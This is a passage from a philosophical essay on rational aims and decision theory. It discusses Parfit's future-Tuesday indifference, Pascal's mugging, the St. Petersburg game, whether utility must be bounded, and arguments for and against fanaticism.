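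In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit also compares the man with ordinary people who put off an ordeal although they know that waiting will make it worse. *Reasons and Persons* describes someone in between, who cares only half as much about anything more than a year away, so he prefers three weeks of pain in 13 months to two weeks in 11 months. Another character gives generously to disaster victims within a mile of his home but won't help people a quarter of a mile further out. All of them care less about some suffering because of where or when it happens. The Tuesday man and the men with the one-year and one-mile limits also draw an arbitrary line, which makes their attitudes easier to criticise than the common preference for postponing pain.

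### Counting blades of grass

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes an aim that sounds at least as strange. An intelligent man earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but his only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic aversion to other people. But if the man really enjoys nothing else and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

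This follows from how Rawls defines a person's good. It depends on the plan of life the person would choose, from among those that satisfy the principles of rational choice, if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. Rawls also believes that people generally prefer activities that make more use of their abilities, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. The grass counter is an exception, and Rawls uses him to show that the definition doesn't depend on the principle. Rawls doesn't offer the example as a reason to reject the definition, though a reader who is sure the man is wasting his life may take it as one.

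On Parfit's view, an aim can be very odd without being irrational. The grass counter enjoys counting, and Parfit doesn't think that what people enjoy can be irrational. We can accept the grass counter's aim and still criticise the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays, because he gets no enjoyment from the agony and will want it to stop as soon as it starts.

### Street's coherent eccentrics

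Sharon Street defended indifference to future Tuesdays in a 2009 paper. She holds that all of a person's reasons depend on that person's own evaluative attitudes. Philosophers also call this view constructivism, although it is about reasons, not utility functions. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) make it more precise by saying that an agent ought to do something if this follows from the agent's evaluative attitudes. On this view, an "ideally coherent eccentric", someone with bizarre values that fit together perfectly, has reason to act on them.

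*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out Street's treatment of the example before objecting to it. Street considers two versions of the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the operation he arranged on Monday. He is then almost at war with himself, and if we dislike his choice, we may be reacting to how he treats his Tuesday self. In the second, he remains indifferent to the pain while he feels it. Street calls this man Indy, and suggests that on Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. Indy feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so it makes sense for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

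Unlike Indy, Parfit's man cares about pain in the normal way when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* also doubts that Indy is really indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain no longer bothered him. He seems to be responding to a difference in the experience, and anyone might prefer pain that doesn't bother them.

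We could separate the two explanations by offering Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce the experiences, and on Tuesday it will make him believe the day is Wednesday, so his usual detachment won't help. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

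This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Parfit's man. It doesn't refute Street's general view, because a Humean can accept that someone who picks the intense suffering is rational and explain our discomfort by how unlike us he is. That response is harder to accept for a coherent Caligula, an imagined emperor who values torturing people for fun, because he may have reason to torture if reasons depend on an agent's attitudes. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), Street's reply involves setting aside some of our intuitions about language. Street can also say that Caligula acts immorally, since calling an act morally wrong is different from saying that the agent has most reason overall to avoid it.

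### The quadrillionth happy day

Pascal's quadrillionth happy day would come about 2.7 trillion years from now, and he values it as much as tomorrow. Parfit's criticism doesn't apply to him, however unbalanced this may seem, because he draws no arbitrary line and gives equally happy days equal weight whenever they come. *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) defends the principle that "mere differences in timing" have no rational significance. If that is right, Pascal would be open to criticism if he discounted happy days just for being later.

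Parfit's criticism applies more easily to some people who would refuse the mugger. Suppose a woman cares equally about each of her next 30,000 happy days and not at all about any day after that. She would give up a million later days to avoid losing an hour from the last day she counts. She resembles the man who draws a line at one year, and "because it is day 30,001" is no better a reason for not caring about a day than "because it is a Tuesday".

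A utility function that levels off smoothly has no such line. It treats each day as worth slightly less than the one before, much as people with the ordinary bias towards the near care gradually less about later pains. In 1984 Parfit thought it "perhaps defensible" to treat distance in time as a reason for caring less, but by 1995 he said that it is no reason for postponing an ordeal. Someone whose utilities level off should therefore have a better reason for discounting a day than its place in the sequence.

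Boredom is not the most promising explanation, because the mugger has promised happy days and must provide better ones if boredom makes them less happy. A more promising explanation is that the person cares about things other than the happiness of each day, such as finishing what they started or how their life is arranged. Parfit discusses couples who want to die at the height of their ecstasy so that it never fades, and he thinks this desire is unusual but not clearly irrational. If people may care that much about how a life is arranged, they may also think that a quadrillion more pleasant days would add little to a life that is already complete.

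So Parfit's examples show neither that Pascal's way of valuing happy days is irrational nor that everyone must share it. Even if reason required Pascal to value happy days equally, he wouldn't have to pay the mugger unless reason also required him to be neutral towards risk.

### Being wrong about one's own values

Pascal could also have perfectly reasonable values and be wrong about what they are. His only support for linear utility in Bostrom's dialogue is a pair of comparisons, such as 2,000 happy days against 1,000, and these are compatible with a utility function that has a ceiling. Take the earlier bounded function, $1 - e^{-d/k}$, with $k$ set to a billion days. The ratio between the utilities of 2,000 days and 1,000 days is then

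$$\frac{1 - e^{-0.000002}}{1 - e^{-0.000001}} \approx 1.999999$$

Nobody could notice the difference from 2 by reflecting on how much they want the days. But an agent with this function and a credence of $10^{-16}$ that the mugger will keep his promise would refuse to give up a day, no matter how much the mugger promised. Pascal's experience of ordinary lengths of time therefore gives him almost no evidence about whether his utility is unbounded.

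Pascal could learn more by considering larger sacrifices. Suppose he expects to live for another 10,000 happy days, and the mugger asks for all of them. If Pascal's utility is linear, he should agree to die tonight for a one in 10 quadrillion chance of more than $10^{20}$ happy days. On the constructivist reading of utility, if he refuses, he was wrong about what he wanted when he described his values to the mugger.

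Hume's view can explain what goes wrong here without faulting any desire. If Pascal hands over his wallet because he has misdescribed his values, he is like the person who wants the fruit because they expect it to taste good, and he should stop wanting to pay when he discovers the mistake. But if he considers the larger sacrifice carefully and still finds it worthwhile, he may have no false belief to correct, and a critic would have to show that the aim itself is irrational.

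It can be hard to tell which of these is happening. Nobody can picture $10^{20}$ days, so Pascal may be reluctant to make the trade because he can't appreciate what he could gain. He may also have had no settled preference about such numbers before the mugger asked, in which case thinking about them creates a preference instead of revealing one. His reluctance is therefore evidence, but not proof, that he has misreported his values.

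### What the theory supports

Suppose Pascal has reported his values correctly. One could conclude that he ought to hand over his wallet, because expected utility theory supports paying. A weaker conclusion is that paying follows from his values and credences, but that the values themselves may be open to criticism.

Rawls makes a similar distinction about the word "good". We can call someone a good assassin without approving of assassination, because we are judging the person's skills by the standards of those who would hire them. We can likewise say that paying is the right choice by the standards of someone who values happy days linearly, while leaving open whether anyone should value them that way.

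Expected utility theory supports only the weaker conclusion. Its axioms don't mention happy days, and as Thoma points out, it rules out certain combinations of preferences but doesn't prescribe anyone's ends. Anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves must therefore regard it as, at best, an incomplete theory of practical rationality. Parfit's account of reasons counts only desires that are not irrational, so anyone who accepts it would have to examine Pascal's aims before advising him to pay.

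A Humean can move from the weaker conclusion to the stronger one by adding the premise that aims are beyond rational criticism. If that premise is true, and Pascal's preferences are coherent and his credences reasonable, nothing is left that could make the payment irrational. The premise comes from Hume's account of desire, not from expected utility theory.

Street's kind of view also allows the step, but only after taking account of everything Pascal values. In Schwartz and Velasco's version, what he ought to do depends on all his evaluative attitudes. If he also cares strongly about not rewarding swindlers, his love of happy days may not imply that he ought to pay.

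Someone who rejects Hume's premise can resist the stronger conclusion, but still has to explain what is wrong with Pascal's aim. Happy days are worth wanting, and Pascal doesn't discriminate arbitrarily between them. A moderate Humean can't criticise the aim on its own, but could object to it if unbounded values turned out to be inconsistent with the axioms.

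## Whether utility may grow without limit

Pascal's utility is linear in happy days, so it has no upper bound. He can still rank the mugger's single offer by its expected utility without breaking an axiom, because the offer has only two possible outcomes. Unbounded utility causes trouble when one prospect has infinitely many possible outcomes.

### The St. Petersburg game

The oldest example is a game that Daniel Bernoulli described in 1738 and credited to his cousin Nicolaus. The host tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The player wins 2 dollars if this takes one toss, 4 dollars if it takes two, and in general $2^n$ dollars if it takes $n$ tosses. The chance that it takes exactly $n$ tosses is $1/2^n$, so the expected winnings are

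$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac18 \times 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$$

The sum grows without limit, so someone who maximises expected money should pay any finite price to play. Yet three in four players will win 4 dollars or less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, many commentators agree with the philosopher Ian Hacking that few of us would pay even 25 dollars to play.

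Bernoulli's answer was that an extra ducat matters more to a pauper than to a rich man. He took utility to be the logarithm of a person's wealth. If we use logarithms to base 2, winning $2^n$ dollars gives a player who owns nothing else a utility of $n$, and the expected utility of the game is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{n}{2^n} = 2$$

This is the utility of 4 dollars. Someone who already has 1,000 dollars should pay up to about 11 dollars to play, and a millionaire up to about 21.

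In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose the host pays $2^{2^n}$ dollars, so the prizes are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Their base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the expected utility is again $1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$. The host can do this to anyone whose utility is unbounded by picking, for each $n$, a prize with a utility of at least $2^n$. If utility rises slowly, he needs bigger prizes. But if utility has a ceiling, no prize is good enough once $2^n$ exceeds it, and the expected utility of the game can't be higher than the ceiling.

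### A ticket worth more than any prize

The original game is enough to cause a problem for Pascal if it pays in happy days, because he must then prefer a ticket for the game to every prize the ticket could win. Suppose the host stops after 1,000 tosses and pays nothing if they all land heads. This shorter game has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of exactly 1,000 days. The full game is better, because it pays the same if tails comes up in the first 1,000 tosses and pays something if it doesn't. Pascal must therefore prefer the full game to 1,000 days for certain. The same argument works for any number of days.

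Pascal knows before he plays that, whatever he wins, he will wish he could exchange it for a new ticket. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, says that playing leads to "certain disappointment". It is also hard to put a value on the ticket. *Evaluating the Infinite* points out that any finite value is too low, because some shortened version of the game is already worth more. But if Pascal gives up something infinitely valuable for a ticket, he is sure to regret it, since he will win only a finite number of days.

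Tarsney shows that everyone with fanatical preferences has this problem, even if they don't calculate expected utilities. Take any outcome $o_1$ and a worse outcome $o_0$. A fanatic must prefer a 1 in 4 chance of some better outcome $o_2$, with $o_0$ otherwise, to getting $o_1$ for certain. They must also prefer a 1 in 8 chance of some $o_3$, with $o_0$ otherwise, to getting $o_2$ for certain, and so on. Let the coin game pay $o_n$ when tails takes $n$ tosses. The game gives at least as good a chance of each outcome as the corresponding long shot, and never pays less than $o_1$, so the fanatic prefers the game to every outcome it could pay.

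### What the axioms imply about a limit

If every prospect has finitely many outcomes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms neither require nor rule out a limit on utility. Someone who ranks such prospects by their expected number of happy days satisfies all four axioms, even though the number of days has no upper limit. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* describes bounded utility as a consequence of continuity, but this is true only if the agent must also rank prospects like the St. Petersburg game.

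If so, Pascal violates continuity. He prefers a ticket for the game to one happy day, and one happy day to nothing, so there should be some probability of getting the ticket that he finds exactly as good as one happy day. Zero is too low, because it gives him nothing. But one in a million is too high, because he thinks the ticket is better than 2 million happy days, and a one-in-a-million chance of 2 million happy days is worth two happy days to him. Every other probability above zero is too high for the same reason.

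Savage's axioms imply a bound more directly. Since his agents must rank even acts that nobody could perform, they must rank St. Petersburg games with any prizes. Goodsell traces the conflict to Savage's axiom P7. If an agent finds one prospect at least as good as every outcome of a second, P7 requires the agent to find the first prospect at least as good as the second. Suppose Pascal can choose between tickets for two games that use different coins. The first game pays the usual prizes, and the second adds one day to each prize. He prefers the first ticket to every prize the second game could pay, so P7 requires him to find it at least as good as the second ticket, even though the second ticket is obviously better.

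We could avoid both results by not requiring agents to rank such games. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the argument doesn't require a reliable host. Suppose the chance that he pays a prize of $2^n$ days is only $1/n$. The expected number of days is then $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$, which still grows without limit.

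Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded* modifies them to allow unbounded utility, making games of infinite utility "second-class citizens" and not counting some of the stranger ones as acts at all. An argument from Savage's axioms to bounded utility therefore also needs a reason to accept those axioms for infinite prospects.

The most appealing reason comes from an infinite version of independence. Under the ordinary axiom, if we divide the possibilities into finitely many cases and one prospect is better in every case, it is better overall. The Countable Sure-Thing Principle extends this to an infinite list of cases.

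Goodsell uses two tickets to show how this principle conflicts with unbounded utility. The first-toss ticket is for the ordinary game, while the second-toss ticket ignores the first toss and starts counting from the second. Each gives a 1/2 chance of 2 days, a 1/4 chance of 4 days and so on, so they should be equally good. Now suppose we learn that, counting from the second toss, tails took $n$ tosses. The second-toss ticket pays $2^n$ days. The first-toss ticket pays 2 days if the first toss landed tails and $2^{n+1}$ days if it landed heads, which on average is

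$$\frac{2 + 2^{n+1}}{2} = 2^n + 1$$

The first-toss ticket is one day better than the other whatever $n$ is, so according to the Countable Sure-Thing Principle it is better overall, and the two tickets can't be equally good.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) blame the preferences that lead to such results, not infinite utility itself. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming continuity. If a complete and transitive ranking of infinite prospects satisfies the infinite version of independence, we can represent it by an ordered list of utilities, in which each entry matters only when the earlier ones tie. Some outcomes can then be infinitely better than others, but every utility in the list is bounded.

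### Two coins and a bad choice

An agent could reject the infinite principles and ask what harm it does. Tarsney's answer is a money pump with a blue coin and a green coin. It works against any fanatic, but Pascal's linear utility lets us put numbers on it. Three tickets pay the following numbers of happy days:

| Tosses until tails | Chance | Green | Blue | Blue Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
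| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| $n$ | $1/2^n$ | $2^n$ | $2^{n+1}$ | $2^{n+2}$ |

The green coin decides the prize for Green, and the blue coin decides the prize for both Blue and Blue Plus. Pascal first chooses between Blue and Blue Plus. If he takes Blue, he has no more choices. If he takes Blue Plus, he sees how the blue coin lands and can then swap his prize for a Green ticket before anyone tosses the green coin.

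Suppose he took Blue Plus and won 32 days. Stochastic dominance requires him to prefer Green to any shortened version of it, and one of those versions is worth more to him than 32 days. By transitivity, he prefers Green to his prize. Preferential Choice requires agents to take the option they prefer when they have no further choices to make, so he swaps his prize for Green, as he would with any other prize.

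Pascal can predict all this at the start. Sophisticated Choice requires him to treat his predictable later choices as fixed, so taking Blue Plus means ending up with Green. His choice is therefore between Blue and Green. Blue's prizes are twice as large at the same odds, so stochastic dominance requires him to prefer Blue, and he takes it.

But he could have taken Blue Plus and kept his prize, which would have given him twice as many days as Blue whichever way the blue coin landed. Tarsney's last principle, Non-Domination, applies to an agent who has rational preferences, knows what choices are coming and expects to make them rationally. Such an agent won't take an action if some plan without it dominates every plan that includes it. Pascal has taken such an action, so his preferences must be irrational.

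Russell and Isaacs observe that people with such preferences will also make sacrifices to avoid information. Pascal would give up a day to stay ignorant of how the blue coin landed until the offer to swap expired, because Blue Plus minus a day is still better than Blue.

An agent who maximises the expected square root of happy days avoids this version of the trap. Green is worth about 5.8 days to them, so they would keep even the smallest prize from Blue Plus. But their utility is unbounded, so squaring every prize in the table would trap them too. No set of prizes can trap an agent whose utility is bounded, because Green then has a finite expected utility and the agent swaps only when their prize is worth less than that.

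### Whether a dominated choice must be irrational

Pascal might try to avoid the trap by deciding at the start to keep his prize and sticking to that decision. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* compares his situation to a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay on reaching town, but once in town the traveller would rather not pay. The traveller needs to be able to commit to paying, which hardly shows that their values are flawed. Tarsney objects that it is hard to see why Pascal's earlier plan should override a preference he now rationally has. Sticking to a plan makes sense when the temptation comes from weakness of will, but Pascal's wish to swap doesn't come from that.

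Tarsney thinks a better reply is to reject Non-Domination. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended a thesis of this kind in 2004, which Goodsell quotes: "In infinite cases, rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options". In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can safely take any finite number, but God will expel her from the garden if she takes infinitely many. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and is expelled. She would do much better if she could commit to stopping at some finite number, but this doesn't show that any of her preferences is irrational.

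The same reply applies to an older argument against unbounded utility by the philosopher Vann McGee. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes how McGee produces a sure loss from an infinite series of bets that each favour the agent. We can construct a similar series with one coin. Pascal makes the first bet, and makes each later bet only if every toss so far has landed heads. On bet number $k$, he gains $2^k$ days if the coin lands heads and loses $2^k - 1$ days if it lands tails. Every bet is worth taking, but when tails comes up, he loses one day more than he has gained on all the earlier bets.

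If the bookmaker stopped after 20 bets, Pascal would be right to accept them all. He would lose one day unless the coin landed heads 20 times in a row, in which case he would gain about 2.1 million days. The loss is certain only if the series is infinite, and nobody will face an infinite series of bets. McGee grants this, but says it would be surprising if we could be rational only because we face a finite number of choices.

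The blue and green coins are harder to dismiss in this way, because Pascal makes at most two choices. The infinity is in how many prizes he might be holding when he makes the second. He can still say that it is bad luck that he can't control his later self, not a fault in his preferences. This is a respectable position for someone with strong independent reasons to be a fanatic. Without such reasons, a choice that leaves him with half of what he could have had looks like good evidence that something is wrong with his preferences.

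### The price of keeping unbounded utility

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano 2022) shows that the conflict doesn't depend on utility functions, or even on complete or transitive preferences. Imagine an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would give up any prize for a coin toss between the next prize and nothing. Take a prospect that gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8 and so on. Replace each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize, and replace "nothing" with a coin toss between nothing and the first prize.

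Every replacement is an improvement, so the new prospect should be better than the old one. But the second prize now has a chance of 1/8, half the first prize's old chance, and 1/8 was also its own old chance. Every later prize likewise keeps its old chance. The two prospects are therefore identical, which would make the prospect better than itself. To avoid this, the agent must deny either that there is such a list of prizes or that improving every part of an infinite mixture improves the whole.

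If losses can grow without limit too, a weaker principle is enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose a prospect gives Pascal a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 day, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27 and so on. These outcomes contribute the following amounts to his expected gain:

$$0.5 - 0.75 + 1.125 - 1.6875 + \cdots$$

If we pair the prospect's first outcome with its second, its third with its fourth and so on, every pair is a gamble worse than no change. If we instead leave the first outcome on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, every part is better than no change. A prospect should surely be worse than no change if all its parts are worse, and better if all its parts are better, so this prospect would have to be both worse and better than no change.

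Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility, though someone who really values extreme outcomes without limit can't just decide to stop. Christiano suggests that such people stop representing uncertainty with probabilities and compare uncertain situations in some entirely different way, though no such alternative exists yet.

Goodsell defends a much less radical response. Goodsell believes that a ceiling on utility would make us care too little about saving large numbers of lives, and gives up the Countable Sure-Thing Principle instead. The resulting theory keeps completeness, transitivity, stochastic dominance and the ordinary sure-thing principle, and Goodsell proves that these are consistent with unbounded utility. The main idea of the proof is to cap all gains and losses at some level, calculate expected utilities under the cap and then keep raising it. If one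 prospect has a higher expected utility than another at every cap above some level, it ranks higher. The St. Petersburg game is worth 11 days with a cap of 1,024 days and 21 days with a cap of about a million. Its value keeps growing with the cap, so it ranks above any fixed number of days. For some pairs of prospects, the order keeps changing as the cap rises, and Goodsell needs a further mathematical construction to rank those.

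The theory has some uncomfortable consequences. The first-toss and second-toss tickets are equally good, even though the first looks better whatever we learn about the later tosses. The theory also allows unlimited gains and losses, so Christiano's second result applies to it. Either some prospect whose parts are all worse than no change isn't itself worse, or some prospect whose parts are all better than no change isn't itself better. Christiano at first called it drastic to give up the principle that rules out both cases, but later became more sympathetic to giving it up.

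More surprisingly, Goodsell's axioms don't guarantee expected utility theory for infinite prospects, even when the expected utility is finite. A prospect that gives $n$ days with probability $1/2^n$ has an expected utility of 2. Under any cap it is worth slightly less than 2, so the method of rising caps ranks it below 2 days for certain. Goodsell thinks we should be wary of adding an axiom to rule this out, because the natural argument for one relies on the principle we have just rejected. Goodsell's theory still implies that Pascal should pay the mugger, because the mugger's single offer has only two outcomes, so the theory ranks it by expected utility.

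*Evaluating the Infinite* instead keeps expected utilities, using the hyperreal numbers described earlier. For the St. Petersburg game, it adds up the contributions of all prizes of at most $n$ days, for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Each total is $\log_2 n$ rounded down, which gives the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on. This sequence represents an infinite number, roughly $\log_2 \omega$, where $\omega$ is the number represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on.

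This method gives up continuity, unless we allow infinitely small probabilities. It also gives up a version of the sure-thing principle on which no prospect can be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. Oddly, if we double every prize in the St. Petersburg game, the running totals come out two days short of double, and so does the value of the game. For some prospects, the value depends on an arbitrary choice in how we construct the infinite numbers. *Evaluating the Infinite* treats comparisons that depend on this choice as indeterminate.

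We could also keep unbounded utility by assuming that a rational agent's credences fall fast enough to make every expected utility finite, as they would under the leverage penalty combined with a simplicity prior. A comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes someone who values each planet equally and has a credence of $1/2^n$ that there are exactly $n$ planets. Their utility is unbounded, but they expect only two planets. Such an agent can satisfy all the axioms, provided that they have preferences only between prospects with finite expected utilities. One objection to this restriction, raised in the discussion below Christiano's post, is that the agent, besides being confident that nobody will ever offer them the St. Petersburg game, has no preference about whether to play it even as a thought experiment, although they can say exactly how much they would like each prize.

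### How high the ceiling must be

The case for a ceiling on utility is strong but not conclusive. The money pump shows at most that fanatical preferences are irrational, and an agent could avoid them by having gaps in their preferences instead of a bounded utility function. But if rational preferences must be complete, and the other ways to avoid fanatical preferences have drawbacks too serious to accept, then Pascal's utility must have a ceiling. It must also have a floor, since the same arguments apply to losses.

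He can keep his ranking of outcomes. A function can rise forever without passing a ceiling, so he can still prefer more happy days to fewer, however many he already has. Consistency also doesn't determine how high the ceiling is. In the earlier function $1 - e^{-d/k}$, a larger $k$ makes extra days lose their value more slowly, but every positive $k$ satisfies continuity and the infinite version of independence, and keeps Pascal safe from the two coins.

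A comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* asks how anyone could work out the upper limit of their own utility. A limit low enough to affect practical decisions looks like a failure to appreciate how much is at stake, while an enormously high one is hard to distinguish from no limit at all. Low and high limits are both consistent, so a critic who wants Pascal to have a low one needs an argument about what is worth caring about or how much risk to accept.

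For example, if Pascal chose a $k$ of $10^{30}$ days, his expected gain from the mugger's original offer would fall short of 99 days by the equivalent of about four millionths of a second, so he would still hand over his wallet.

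## Arguments that everyone should take the long odds

Pascal can put the ceiling on his utility wherever he likes and still be consistent. Several philosophers think he has less freedom, because reason or morality requires everyone to accept a long shot if the prize is large enough. Their more interesting arguments start from principles weaker than the claim that everyone should maximise expected value, since assuming that claim would mean assuming most of what they want to prove.

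### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying woman who has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability $0.999^2$. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

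The early trades are superb. After ten of them, she has a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years. After 693, her chance of living past tonight is down to a half. After 50,000, she holds a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that works with probability

$$0.999^{50{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}$$

This is a chance of less than one in $10^{21}$, and she dies that night. Each ticket seemed better than the one before, but she has traded a certain year of life for almost certain death.

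Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of the value of risky prospects is reckless, is timid or breaks the transitivity axiom. Recklessness is almost the same as fanaticism.

According to a timid theory, a bigger prize can't always make up for a slight loss of probability, however strictly we define "slight". More precisely, for any standard of when two probabilities count as close, there is some payoff $x$ and two close probabilities $p > q$ such that getting $x$ with probability $p$ is no worse than getting $y$ with probability $q$, however large $y$ is.

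Every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. Suppose a theory isn't timid. Then, on some standard of what counts as slight, a large enough prize always makes up for a slight loss of probability. A finite number of slight losses can take us from certainty to any probability above zero, and we can make every step an improvement by raising the prize enough. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

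If the devil multiplies the number of years by ten at each trade, someone whose utility is the logarithm of that number would stop after about 1,000 trades, because another factor of ten would then raise their utility by less than 0.1 per cent. He could keep them trading by squaring the number of years each time, which doubles their utility. But he can't keep someone trading indefinitely if their utility is bounded, however many years he offers.

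Under expected utility theory, being timid about gains is the same as having a ceiling on utility. The agent with utility $1 - e^{-d/k}$ and a $k$ of $10^{30}$ days, who still hands his wallet to Bostrom's mugger, accepts 29 of the devil's trades, which gives him a 97 per cent chance of $10^{29}$ years. He refuses the thirtieth because he is already so close to his ceiling that no number of extra years is worth losing another thousandth of his chance. This seems a good place to stop. The trade he refuses looks as good as the ones he accepted, but Wilkinson grants that some readers will think this a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism.

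### What a ceiling costs

Beckstead and Thomas try to raise the price with cases that don't depend on a long series of trades. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life would take someone extremely close to their ceiling, and they must choose between two prospects that depend on one toss of a fair coin:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10^{10}$ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
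| B | $10^{80}$ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra years in B add almost nothing to this person's utility, so they prefer A to avoid one second of misery. The choice involves no tiny probabilities, so it is harder to excuse as a sensible reluctance to bet on very unlikely outcomes. If the ceiling on utility is raised, the same problem arises with larger numbers.

Someone with a ceiling might think that a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people is no worse than a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number, however large. In the next case, a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, but with a 1 per cent risk of a fault, in which case it saves 999. This is surely an improvement. A second modification changes these numbers to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 such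 modifications, there is a 9.9 per cent chance overall of saving $10^{1003}$ people, and otherwise nobody is saved. The person with the ceiling must reject at least one modification, although each one multiplies the number saved by ten if there is no fault and lowers it by only one if there is a fault, which is 99 times less likely.

People may still favor long shots when value has a ceiling. In another example, the inhabitants of a utopia are almost certain that their past was good, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If the past was good, the world is already close to its maximum value, so further benefits add very little. The inhabitants may therefore prefer a benefit that a few people get only if the conspiracy is real to one that everyone alive gets if it isn't.

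These cases are more persuasive for some goods than for others. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra years of happy life is limited, and they find a limit on the value of helping more people even less plausible. A limit on how bad losses can be seems worse still, because it implies that beyond some point further years of agony barely matter.

Recklessness also has problems. Anyone who would accept any odds for a large enough finite reward should presumably accept the same odds for an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are very confident, though not certain, that infinite rewards are impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources on research into infinite rewards instead of building a utopia. The trilemma is therefore a paradox, and we need some other reason to reject timidity to turn it into a proof that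 everyone must be fanatical.

### The same chances for everyone

One such reason comes from the interests of individuals. Tarsney sets out the argument in detail, though he doesn't accept it in the end. Suppose we could cure a painful illness for everyone in a town, but it would be better to leave the town as it is and create 1,000 very happy people elsewhere. The argument assumes that, whatever good we could do, creating some number of happy people instead would be better. Tarsney calls this assumption Positive Additions.

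Now divide the future into ten equally likely states, and consider ten groups of 1,000 possible people. Neither of the following prospects includes the cure:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | ... | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | group 1 exists | group 2 exists | group 3 exists | ... | group 10 exists |
| Gathered | all ten groups exist | no group exists | no group exists | ... | no group exists |

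Spread adds 1,000 happy people whatever happens, so each of its possible outcomes is better than the cure. According to Superdominance, if every possible outcome of one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, we must prefer the first. We must therefore prefer Spread to the cure.

Next, we compare Spread with Gathered from each person's point of view. A member of group 7 has a one in ten chance of a happy life under Spread, because state 7 has that probability. They have the same chance under Gathered, because state 1 is equally likely. This is true of every member of every group, and the townspeople's prospects don't change either. Anteriority requires us to be indifferent between two prospects if they give each possible person the same probability of each kind of life, including no life at all. So we must be indifferent between Spread and Gathered.

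By transitivity, we must prefer Gathered to the cure. But Gathered is a one in ten chance of 10,000 happy people and a nine in ten chance of benefiting no one. With a million states and a million groups, the same reasoning requires us to prefer a one in a million chance of a billion happy people to the cure. We can make the chance as small as we like, so the argument establishes fanaticism without assuming expected utility theory.

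Anteriority is attractive because it follows from two simple ideas. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. And how good a prospect is for a person depends only on that person's own chances.

But Anteriority also rules out a good deal more than anti-fanaticism. Someone who maximises the expected square root of the number of people added has an unbounded utility function, and so is already a fanatic. Spread is worth about 31.6 to them and Gathered is worth 10, so they aren't indifferent. If adding nobody has a utility of 0, Anteriority requires 10,000 people to have exactly ten times the utility of 1,000. Since the groups can be of any size and there can be any number of them, we get

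$$u(mn) = m\,u(n)$$

for all whole numbers $m$ and $n$. Only a linear function of the number of people satisfies this. For expected utility maximisers, Anteriority therefore amounts to a demand for neutrality towards risk, and anyone who doubts that reason requires this neutrality has the same grounds for doubting Anteriority.

In Tarsney's Great Escape example, the demand seems wrong. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in 50 years, and humanity has the resources to build only one type of starship. Design 1 will work only if one physical theory is true, and Design 2 only if an equally likely rival theory is true. If the first theory is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, all too far away for us ever to meet. If the second is true, we are almost certainly alone. The same people will crew the ship in either case, and nobody's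 chances depend on which design we choose.

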